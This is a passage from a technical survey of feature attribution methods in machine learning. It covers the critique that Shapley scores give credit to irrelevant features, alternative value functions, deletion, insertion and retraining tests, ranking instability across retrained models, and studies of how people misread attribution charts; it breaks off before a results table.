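One of their classifiers takes three binary features and outputs $x_2$ when $x_1$ is 1 and $x_3$ when $x_1$ is 0. The table gives, for two inputs, the average output when some features are known and the rest are independent fair bits.

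| Known features | Input (1,0,1), output 0 | Input (1,1,1), output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_2$ | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| $x_3$ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley scores | (−1/4, −3/8, 1/8) | (0, 3/8, 1/8) |
| Minimal sets | $\{x_1, x_2\}$ | $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$ |

At (1,0,1), $x_3$ is irrelevant, because the output doesn't depend on it once $x_1$ is 1. Its Shapley score is nevertheless 1/8, because learning its value raises the average output whenever $x_1$ is unknown. At (1,1,1), $x_1$ is relevant but scores 0. Learning $x_1$ raises the average by 1/4 if only $x_2$ is known and lowers it by 1/4 if only $x_3$ is known, and the two effects cancel.

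*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), by the same two researchers, proves that for any number of features from four upwards, there are models in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. Its smallest example outputs 1 when $x_4$ is 1 and exactly one of the other three features is 0. At (1,1,1,1) the output is 0 whatever the value of $x_4$, yet $x_4$ scores 0.17 and the others score −0.12 each.

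*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) finds the problem in published models. One is a decision tree that diagnoses a disease from signs such as vomiting and a stiff neck. For 151 of its 768 possible inputs, or about 20%, some irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than some relevant one. For a tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe, the figure was 17%. These percentages count every possible input equally, so they do not estimate how often the problem would affect real patients.

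### Replies, and a different value function

None of these examples violates a Shapley axiom, because the axioms constrain the value function, not the classifier. A defender of Shapley scores can therefore reply that they describe how an average changes as features become known, while relevance concerns guarantees.

Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply. They doubt that any interpretation of the scores could avoid misleading people when a feature that plays no part in the explanation gets the largest score. They also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who promoted Shapley scores in 2010 partly because a feature with no influence gets a score of 0.

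A score of zero does not show that a feature is unimportant, nor does a non-zero score show that it matters to this prediction. But relevance isn't the only sensible standard. At (1,1,1), changing $x_1$ alone leaves the output at 1, because $x_3$ is also 1, so a score of 0 correctly predicts the effect of that change. Relevance also has no degrees. A feature counts as relevant whether it breaks the guarantee for one input in a million or for half of them.

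Huang and Marques-Silva report that their initial experiments with fixed baselines, instead of an average, found even more conflicts. For example, with a baseline of (0,0,0), their classifier's scores at (1,0,1) are (−1/2, 0, 1/2). The relevant feature $x_2$ scores 0 because its value equals the baseline, and the irrelevant $x_3$ scores 1/2.

The researchers' own remedy keeps the Shapley formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) blames the faults entirely on the choice of value function, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) explores replacements. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, recommend

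$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing } S \text{ guarantees the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With this value function, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. The classifier's scores become (1/2, 1/2, 0) at (1,0,1) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) at (1,1,1).

However, whether a set of features guarantees the output depends on which inputs one needs to guard against, so the dispute over the unused feature in the running example returns. If all eight combinations of bits are possible, only $\{X_1, X_2\}$ guarantees the output at (1,1,1), and the scores are (1/2, 1/2, 0). If only the four combinations in the data are possible, $\{X_2, X_3\}$ also guarantees it, and the scores are (1/6, 2/3, 1/6).

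The new value function also discards information. A set of features that makes the prediction 99.9% certain is worth 0, the same as an empty set. For numerical outputs, the analyst must decide how small a change counts as no change.

Checking guarantees for a complex model can be impractical, so Létoffé and colleagues' tool, nuSHAP, checks them only on a sample of inputs. When there are many features, a few values may match only one row of the sample, in which case they trivially guarantee that row's prediction. The researchers compared nuSHAP's rankings with those of the SHAP tool on 11 data sets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0 for handwritten digits and 0.84 for iris flowers. They conclude that the rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which fits most of the data sets but not the iris data. Low overlap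 shows that the definitions differ in practice but doesn't show which is better.

### Deletion and insertion

For large models, most researchers use tests that don't rely on formal guarantees. A deletion test removes features from the highest score to the lowest and plots the model's output after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts with every feature removed and restores the highest-scoring ones first, so a larger area is better. In language processing, the corresponding measures are comprehensiveness, the drop in output after removing the top features, and sufficiency, the drop when only the top features remain.

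Like Shapley scores, these tests need a rule for what replaces a removed feature, so they are not neutral. The table shows the running example's output at (1,1,1) after zero, one, two and three removals under three such rules.

| Order of removal | Set to 0 | Drawn from the data (marginal) | Inferred from what remains (conditional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1, X_2, X_3$ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1, 1, 1/2, 1/4 |
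| $X_2, X_1, X_3$ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 |
| $X_2, X_3, X_1$ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 |

Marginal Shapley scores rank $X_1$ and $X_2$ equally and $X_3$ last, which allows either of the first two orders. Conditional Shapley scores rank $X_2$ first and the other two equally, which allows either of the last two orders. For each kind of score, both allowed orders are the best possible when the test removes features by the same rule as the score, but one of them does worse when the test uses the other rule.

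The same advantage appears in published tests. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that Value Zeroing, which scores a word by the effect of zeroing it, should in theory do best when the test measures the change in the predicted probability. This is strictly true only for the first word removed. For example, if either of two words alone is enough for the prediction, zeroing one at a time has no effect, so both score 0.

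*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) modifies the attribution method RISE and the deletion test. On one classifier, the modified RISE did 14% better than the original on the ordinary deletion test and 25% better on the modified test.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) goes further by treating faithfulness measures as attribution methods. It shows that deletion assigns importance to a feature that, like breakfast in the diabetes example, carries no information about the outcome but helps the model correct another feature. The paper describes this as a fault, which is right for the scientist's purpose but not for the auditor's.

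Removal can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that even masking pixels at random lowered the output quickly at first. Part of the drop therefore comes from damage to the picture rather than the loss of the pixels that mattered.

A fill that changes the image less may remove too little information. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) replaced segments of an image with each segment's average colour and found that this removed less information than using one colour for all of them. The effect was stronger with smaller segments, whose average colours preserve more of the picture.

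Even when removed parts of an image are filled in realistically, the resulting curves are hard to interpret. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) filled the gaps with a simple inpainting algorithm. The model's output initially fell faster for integrated gradients than for the other methods, but then levelled off. The review links the early drop to adversarial examples, which are small changes that fool a network. A steep initial drop therefore does not prove that a method has found the evidence the network normally uses.

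### Retraining after removal

A retraining test removes the top-ranked features from the training data, trains a new model on the rest, and measures how much accuracy falls. The new model has learned from incomplete inputs, so its accuracy doesn't fall just because such inputs are unfamiliar.

But the test now concerns a different model. In the running example, $X_1$ would come out as unimportant, as it did under the predictive-risk scores, because a new model can use $X_3$ instead. A feature is effectively absent only to the extent that a new model cannot reconstruct it from the others. The test therefore favours scores based on conditional information over scores that describe the original model.

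If the removed positions differ from image to image, the new model may also learn from the positions themselves, much as a predictor can decode a selector's choices. *The Attribution Impossibility* explains that retraining alone can change the ranking of correlated features, so a single retrained model is weak evidence.

### Benchmarks from 2026

Deletion and insertion remain the usual tests, and recent results still depend on how the tests are scored. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compares eight methods on models that answer questions about images. Its own method, VTRACE, came first on all four measures for correctly answered questions in the MMStar benchmark, with an insertion score of 0.603. AttnLRP, the propagation method for transformers, came second on insertion with 0.560. When insertion was scored another way, VTRACE stayed first but AttnLRP dropped to fifth.

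Deletion and insertion can also favour different methods. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) studies models that label every pixel of an image. A method that scores regions by intervening on them did best on deletion, as one would expect, because the method and the test share a procedure. A gradient method did best on insertion, which tended to reward broader maps. The paper therefore does not rank methods by insertion alone.

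The method with the better area under the curve may not be better at every point on it. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026), a learned mask had the better area on both tests, but covering parts of the image one at a time gave steeper curves for roughly the first 20% of pixels. Someone who wants only the few most important pixels might therefore prefer the simpler method.

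Some researchers now use more than one method of removing part of the input. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, average-coloured and blurred replacements. Averaging reduces the influence of any one replacement but hides whether the results differ between them. *READ* (2026), which explains models that process video, reports separate results for replacing a region with the clip's average and for dropping it from the sequence.

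Other papers use a weaker test. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) masked parts of 30 sales histories and found that the forecast changed significantly faster when the parts were masked in order of their scores than in random order. This comparison can expose a useless method but cannot show which of two reasonable methods is better. The same is true of a randomization test, which checks that the scores depend on the trained weights.

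*AttributionLab* (2023) avoids the problem of absence by designing networks whose relevant features are known in advance and comparing the scores directly with those features. Because a hand-designed network may not resemble a trained one, the paper also checks its findings on a network trained on ImageNet.

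## When the definitions agree, and when a ranking survives retraining

In the running example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent fair bits, $X_3$ is a copy of $X_1$, and the model outputs 1 when $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both 1. The table compares the attribution scores under the different definitions. The first 13 rows give scores for the output at (1,1,1). The last six give scores for all inputs together, assuming that the true outcome equals the model's output.

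| Score | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Reason for the score of $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, baseline (0,0,0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Unread by the model |
| Shapley, marginal | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | Unread |
| Integrated gradients, for $x_1x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Unread |
| LRP, for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, no bias share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Unread |
| LRP, for $x_2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | Unread |
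| Shapley over guarantees, all eight inputs possible | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Unread |
| Shapley over guarantees, only four possible | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 | Reveals $X_1$ |
| Shapley, conditional | 0.167 | 0.417 | 0.167 | Reveals $X_1$ |
| Shapley, divergence in bits | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Reveals $X_1$ |
| Shapley, fall in entropy in bits | 0.104 | 0.604 | 0.104 | Reveals $X_1$ |
| Shapley, causal, if $X_3$ causes $X_1$ | 0.167 | 0.417 | 0.167 | Causes $X_1$ |
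| The same, adding causes first | 0 | 0.417 | 0.333 | Causes $X_1$ |
| Average output, other features uniform | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Every feature gets the average |
| Information alone, in bits | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.311 | Reveals $X_1$ |
| Largest added information, in bits | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Reveals $X_1$ |
| Shapley shares of information, in bits | 0.187 | 0.437 | 0.187 | Reveals $X_1$ |
| Shapley shares of the fall in squared error | 0.042 | 0.104 | 0.042 | Reveals $X_1$ |
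| Information given the other features, in bits | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Redundant |
| Rise in squared error without the feature | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | Redundant |

These scores are all exact, so computing them more accurately would not make them agree. Scores that depend only on the function give $X_3$ a 0 because the model never reads it. Conditional information gives 0 to both $X_3$ and $X_1$, even though the model reads $X_1$, because each input already provides everything the other could add. The rewired network in the fifth row produces the same pattern, but there $X_1$ scores 0 because it acts by keeping a neuron silent.

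Most of the positive scores arise because seeing $X_3$ reveals $X_1$. The causal scores also require the assumption that $X_3$ causes $X_1$, which the data cannot confirm.

If $X_3$ were a third independent coin flip, all these definitions except the uniform average would give it 0. The disagreement therefore depends on the copying, and more general results show which other properties of a problem can make definitions disagree.

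### When two kinds of irrelevance coincide

Raskutti and colleagues compare functional irrelevance, where the function does not depend on a feature, with conditional irrelevance, where the feature adds no information about the outcome once all the others are known. The two coincide if the outcome is an exact function of the features and the other features never determine the one in question. With the other features fixed, that feature can still vary and nothing else can change the outcome, so the outcome varies with the feature exactly when the function depends on it.

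This covers only inputs that can occur, since a function may respond to a feature at combinations of values that don't occur in the population. In the lemma, a slope of zero also counts as functional irrelevance, which fails if there is a gap in the feature's possible values. For example, if a feature is always below 1 or above 2, the outcome could be 0 below the gap and 1 above it. The slope would then be zero at every value the feature takes, even though the feature changes the outcome.

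The equivalence fails when features are redundant. If $X_2 = X_1$ and the outcome is $\tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2$, neither feature adds information about the outcome once the other is known, but the function depends on both.

The agreement can fail in the opposite direction when the outcome is noisy. Suppose a fair bit $V$ sets the spread of an outcome. The outcome is 1 or −1 when $V=0$ and 3 or −3 when $V=1$, with both signs equally likely. The average outcome is 0 either way, so a model that predicts the average can ignore $V$, even though $V$ carries 1 bit of information about the outcome.

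A second result connects conditional information with predictive risk, under which a feature is irrelevant if leaving it out does not raise the lowest achievable error. The two notions coincide under two conditions:

- The class is rich enough to contain the true probabilities, both with the feature and, if they do not depend on it, without it.
- The error measure is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that only the true probabilities minimize the average error.

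Logarithmic loss is such a rule, but squared error for a single guess is not, because minimizing it requires only the correct mean. Knowing $V$ reduces the average logarithmic loss by 1 bit but leaves the lowest achievable squared error unchanged.

If the model class is too narrow, a feature can reduce error without adding information. For example, let $X_1$ be uniform between −1 and 1, and let $X_2$ and the outcome both equal $X_1^2$. $X_2$ adds no information once $X_1$ is known, but a linear model cannot square $X_1$, so its lowest mean squared error rises from 0 to 4/45 without $X_2$. A model flexible enough to square $X_1$ could drop $X_2$ with no increase in error.

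Information and causation can also coincide when an experimenter assigns a feature's values at random. In that case, the feature on its own carries no information about the outcome exactly when changing it has no effect on the outcome's distribution. Without random assignment, a common cause can create an association between the feature and the outcome.

Some procedures that look different measure the same quantity. Du and colleagues show that, under squared error, leave-one-covariate-out equals half the increase in error when one redraws a feature from its distribution given the others. Both equal

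$$\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] \mid X_{-j}\right)\right]$$

Agreement between these procedures is a useful check on the computation, but it cannot show that conditional relevance is the right notion for the question.

### What a score of zero establishes

Raskutti and colleagues distinguish the kind of irrelevance a method is meant to detect from the kind a score of zero establishes, because the two can differ. For mutual information, both are independence. Correlation is also meant to detect independence, but it can be zero when the variables have a curved relationship. Integrated gradients gives 0 to any feature the function does not depend on, but it can also give 0 to a feature the function does depend on, because positive and negative slopes along the path can cancel.

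Shapley scores based on predictive risk have the opposite problem, because they can be positive for a feature that is irrelevant to risk. Consider the chain

$$X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$$

in which each variable after $X_1$ equals the previous one plus independent noise. Once $X_3$ is known, neither $X_1$ nor $X_2$ helps to predict $Y$. Suppose $X_1$ and each noise term have a variance of 1. On their own, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ then explain 1, 2 and 3 units of the variance of $Y$, and a group explains as much as its member closest to $Y$.

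| Score | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in squared error without the feature | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley share | 1/3 | 5/6 | 11/6 |

$X_1$ adds 1 unit when it arrives first, in a third of the orders, and nothing otherwise, so its share is 1/3. This share does not measure a causal effect either. If the variables are normally distributed, a chain with every arrow reversed could produce the same data and the same scores, but changing $X_1$ in that chain would have no effect on $Y$.

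MinShap replaces Shapley's average contribution with the smallest one, whereas Catav and colleagues use the largest. In the chain, MinShap gives (0, 0, 1), which matches the rise in error. However, the smallest contribution is also 0 for a feature that is useful only in combination with others. MinShap gave every feature 0 in simulations by Raskutti and colleagues where features mattered only through interactions.

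It also gave 0 to all 300 molecular measurements in their analysis of 461 breast tumours. These were highly correlated. For a typical measurement, the strongest correlation with another was 0.72. The other methods gave some nonzero scores, but they favoured different measurements. Integrated gradients gave a high score to the protein beta-catenin because the predicted probability of a tumour type changed sharply with its level. The knockoff method, which compares each feature with a synthetic control that imitates its correlations, detected no information in beta-catenin beyond that in the other measurements. These findings are compatible, since a model can respond strongly to a redundant feature.

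### Disagreement about a single model

Analysts rarely know the correct scores for a trained model, but they can measure how often methods conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) first asked 25 practitioners what they counted as disagreement. All but one said raw scores from different methods were not directly comparable. Most looked at the top features, their order and the signs of their scores.

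The researchers then compared six methods on tabular data, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on criminal-justice records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple cases. For a news classifier, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

Agreement between the methods followed a pattern. On the criminal-justice records, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two groups disagreed with each other. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure only the slope, while the other two also multiply it by how far the feature is from its baseline. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both remove segments of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90.

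*Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) found the same division between the two groups of gradient methods. Integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated at 0.96 or higher, but the correlation between integrated gradients and plain gradients was as low as −0.35. According to the paper, the close agreement shows consistency between related methods but does not establish faithfulness.

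Methods can also agree on which features are important but disagree on their order. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but their rank correlation on those eight was 0.43 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship). LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. Someone who must report the main reason for refusing credit would get little help from the overlap.

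Scores for units inside a network also conflict. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) ranked 116 sparse features by their importance to a sentiment classifier. Two gradient-based methods and SHAP had rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but none correlated appreciably with the weights of a simple classifier trained on the same kind of features.

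According to Sarpong and Commey, a conflict between two methods reveals a fault in a method only if both use the same value function, baseline, path and distribution of altered inputs. They advise first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features. If repeated runs of one method with fixed settings disagree, however, that method is unstable.

### Why a ranking can change after retraining

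Even a single method with fixed settings can give different rankings when someone trains the model again. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask for three properties:

- The ranking is faithful: it places one feature above another whenever the model gives it a higher score.
- It is stable: every model trained by the same procedure gets the same ranking.
- It is complete: it puts every pair of features in order. This has nothing to do with scores adding up.

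Suppose one possible model scores feature $j$ above feature $k$, and another scores $k$ above $j$. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say $j$. A stable ranking must then also put $j$ first for the second model. But a ranking faithful to the second model must put $k$ first, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once.

The proof is only a few lines long because the premise already assumes most of what it needs. The running example satisfies the premise. A model that uses $X_1$ and another that uses $X_3$ give the same output on every input that occurs, but their marginal scores rank the two features in opposite orders. More generally, suppose that swapping two features leaves the population unchanged and that the training procedure treats them identically. Swapping them inside a trained model then gives an equally accurate model with their scores exchanged.

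Correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable, though the paper's subtitle suggests it does. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models, which sum the outputs of many small decision trees, on measurements of breast tumours. The largest perimeter and largest area had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order differed in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but distinct importance, and their order differed in only 2%. On a set of Lending Club loans, none of the correlated pairs was unstable.

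To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public data sets, changing only the random seed. They called a data set unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. By this standard, 52 data sets, or 68%, were unstable. The rate was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

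They describe 68% as a conservative lower bound because 20 models often fail to reveal a true minority rate of 10%. But judging each data set by its worst pair raises the figure. If 5% of possible models order a pair differently, that pair has about an 8% chance of crossing the threshold with 20 models, and a data set with hundreds of correlated pairs has many chances for at least one to cross it. The survey shows that data sets commonly contain an unstable pair, but it doesn't show that most of a typical ranking is unreliable.

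In one simulation, researchers generated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43.2% would receive a different main reason for the refusal depending on which model the lender used.

Some of the variation could come from computing the scores rather than from retraining. Caraker and colleagues checked this by running KernelSHAP 20 times on one fixed neural network, each time with a different sample of background data. Only 11% of feature pairs were unstable, compared with 87% when they retrained the network. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) also found that differences between models were generally the larger source of variation on two data sets, with some exceptions.

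### Models that give the same answers

Choosing a different type of model can also change the ranking. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP scores for pairs of models that gave the same yes-or-no predictions. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons on 24 data sets. Tree models agreed with one another more than with linear models. Two models can give the same answer with different probabilities, though, so part of the disagreement may reflect real differences in what they compute.

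The same paper argues that, as the amount of data grows, tree models with the same predictions must converge to the same SHAP scores. This conflicts with the impossibility theorem, and it fails in the running example, where a tree that uses $X_1$ and another that uses $X_3$ make the same predictions but have different marginal scores, however much data one collects. The paper reports perfect agreement between tree models in one experiment, but the experiment removed the randomness in training that could have produced different trees.

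For image models, *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) found that Grad-CAM maps agreed much less across architectures than within the same architecture. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), however, LIME ranked the same feature first on essentially every test input for 27 similarly accurate wine-quality models from two different families. The paper concludes that the models reflect the true importance of that feature. But SHAP's rankings varied more across the same models, so LIME's simple local approximations may also have hidden some differences.

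### Averaging over models and reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains $M$ models with different random seeds and averages each feature's absolute SHAP scores across the models. If two features play interchangeable roles, their averages approach the same value as $M$ grows, and the analyst reports a tie.

Finite averages almost never match exactly, so the analyst needs a rule for declaring a tie. The researchers divide the average difference between two features' scores by its standard error and treat the features as tied if the result is below 1.96. This rule can also produce a tie when the features really differ but $M$ is too small to show it.

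The number of models needed depends on the gap between the features. Let $\Delta$ be the gap in their average scores and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the difference from one model to the next. To keep the chance of the wrong order at or below 5%, one needs about

$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

For the perimeter and area of the breast tumours, $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15, so the formula requires 120 models. The paper's summary states that 25 models reduce the rate of reversals below 1%, but its comparison on synthetic data gives 3% to 4%, and the rate for these two tumour features was still 29.8%. It fell to 0 with 50 models, but only 50 models existed. If the ensembles were sampled from those 50 without repeats, only one ensemble of that size was possible, so there was no different ensemble to compare it with.

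Other work also suggests that a modest number of models can help. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared importance rankings from the single best decision tree with rankings from 10,000 good trees. The rank correlation reached 0.7 on only five data sets, but on 17 when the best 100 trees replaced the single tree.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit on what complete and linear attribution scores can predict. Caraker and colleagues present their own theorem as complementary to this result, but misdescribe it as proving that completeness (scores adding up) and linearity cannot coexist. Marginal Shapley values have both properties. Averaging over models does not remove the limit, because the average of complete and linear scores is itself a complete and linear score for the average model.

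Averaging also changes what the scores explain. In the running example, averaging the marginal scores of the original model and its rival gives (0.1875, 0.375, 0.1875), so $X_1$ and $X_3$ tie, each with half as much credit as $X_2$. That tie is correct for a scientist deciding which measurements carry the signal. But if the scores are meant to explain why the original model rejected a loan applicant, they give credit to $X_3$, which that model doesn't use.

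## What people can read from each kind of score

A score can be correct under its own definition and still mislead someone who uses it to answer a different question. The table gives a correct reading and a common misreading of some typical scores. The first two rows use the running example, in which the model outputs 1 when $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both 1. The last row uses the network $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at (1,1).

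| Score | Correct reading | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley score of 0.375 for $X_1$ at (1,1,1) | The output is 0.75 above average, and $X_1$ accounts for half of that gap, averaged over all orders. | Setting $X_1$ to 0 would lower the output by 0.375. |
| Mutual information of 0.311 bits for $X_1$ | On average, seeing $X_1$ removes 0.311 of the 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. | $X_1$ makes the outcome 31% more likely. |
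| Bright region in a Grad-CAM map | Weighted by their average gradients, the activations here add up to more than elsewhere in this picture. | Covering this region would lower the class score. |
| Drop of 0.25 under mean ablation of the hidden unit | Holding the unit at its average lowers the output for this input by 0.25. | The unit produces a quarter of the output. |

### Shares, bits and regions

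Raising a feature that has a positive share of the output can lower the output, though readers often take a positive share as advice to raise the feature. Kumar and colleagues give an example with one feature, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and the output at $x = 1$ is 2, so $x$ scores 2. But the output is highest at $x = 1$, so raising $x$ from there lowers the output.

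People can also misread the size of a score. In the running example, $X_1$ has a score of 0.375, but setting it to 0 lowers the output by 1. The score is the average of what $X_1$ adds when the features are revealed in different orders, which is 0.25 if $X_2$ is still unknown and 0.5 if it is known. According to Sarpong and Commey, some published papers claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score.

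A share has the same unit as the output it explains. A classifier's output is often the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". A score of 0.5 in log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 62%, but raises 95% only to 97%.

Readers also need to know which baseline a score is measured against. Kumar and colleagues note that scores relative to the average explain why the model gave this output rather than the average one, and that there may be no real case with that average output. In the running example the average is 0.25, which the model never outputs. A rejected loan applicant may care more about the difference from an approved applicant, which requires a different baseline.

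A score in bits does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. Swapping the model's 0 and 1 outputs leaves the score of $X_1$ at 0.311 bits. Bits also do not translate directly into accuracy. Someone who always guesses 0 is right 75% of the time, and seeing $X_1$ does not improve on that, because the outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when $X_1$ is 1. Seeing $X_2$ as well adds 0.5 bits and raises accuracy to 100%.

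A bright region in an activation map can count against the class. In the earlier example with two locations, Grad-CAM gave the second location a positive value although that location lowered the class score from 12 to 10. Software also usually rescales each map to its own maximum, so the same shade of red can represent different strengths of evidence in different maps.

### What one number per feature hides

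Three quite different models can give two features the same Shapley scores. Both features are 1 in the input, and the baseline is (0,0).

| Model | Output with one feature on | Output with both on | Shapley scores | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed (AND) | 0 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| Either enough (OR) | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | −1 |

Switching off one feature removes the whole output of the first model, half the output of the second and none of the third. Someone who sees only the Shapley scores cannot tell which of these will happen. The last column can, because it gives the pair's Harsanyi dividend, the amount the pair adds beyond the two features separately:

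$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

For the AND model, a fuller explanation assigns 0 to each feature alone and 1 to the pair. The Shapley value splits that 1 equally between the two features. The interaction depends on the baseline, as the scores do, and falls to 0.25 with marginal draws in the running example.

With more features, the other features can affect how much a pair adds. In 1999 Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens proposed averaging the difference over every group $S$ of the other features:

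$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\left[v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S)\right]$$

The SHAP software subtracts half of each pair's interaction from a feature's Shapley score and reports the remainder as the feature's main effect. In the AND model this gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is correct. But if a model multiplies three features, all equal to 1, each pair gets 1/2 and each main effect is 1/3 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/6, although no feature changes the output on its own. The Shapley–Taylor index, which Mukund Sundararajan, Kedar Dhamdhere and Ashish Agarwal proposed in 2020, gives each feature 0 and each pair 1/3. Both methods have to divide the three-feature interaction among scores for single features and pairs, and they divide it differently.

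Scoring groups of features as well as single features produces many more scores. A model with 20 features has 190 pairs, plus all the larger groups. The extra detail may not help people. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. In that study, people could predict a model's output more accurately when the model was transparent and had few features, but transparency made them worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because of information overload.

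### Reading a chart of scores

Even professionals misread these charts. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model trained on census data and asked questions designed to reveal six common problems. For example, the researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Five participants used SHAP charts and six used a tool for models that add up one curve per feature. Only four of the 11 noticed the problem with age. One SHAP user, after some checks, concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

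In a later survey of 197 data scientists, the researchers rearranged the feature names for about half of the participants so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This lowered confidence in the model but had no detectable effect on how ready participants thought it was for use. Across both tools, only 5.6% accurately described what the score axis meant in a chart of a single prediction, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. The study found misplaced trust, but it had no group without charts, so it could not measure how much of that trust the charts caused.

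*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* compared people's decisions with and without Shapley scores. In 3,735 case reviews, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, saw either no explanation or one of eight versions of the scores. No version reliably improved the accuracy of their decisions. With conditional scores, the odds of reporting higher confidence were 58% greater than with no explanation. The odds of a correct decision were almost unchanged (a ratio of 0.99, with a standard error of 0.19), though a modest benefit or harm remains possible. The paper warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, but higher confidence is only indirect evidence of it.

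*CoAX* (2026) studied how people predict an AI's decisions from importance or attribution scores. It excluded 165 people who failed a simple comprehension check after a tutorial and kept 335. Some of those excluded may have been inattentive rather than confused, but a study that screens participants this way probably overstates how well the public would understand the scores.

### Predicting a model from heatmaps

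If people learn how a model works from a heatmap, they should be able to predict its answers to new pictures. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 online participants. Each participant studied examples of a model's answers, usually with heatmaps, and then predicted its answers to new pictures without heatmaps. One control group saw maps of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the model. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions after the third and last round of training.

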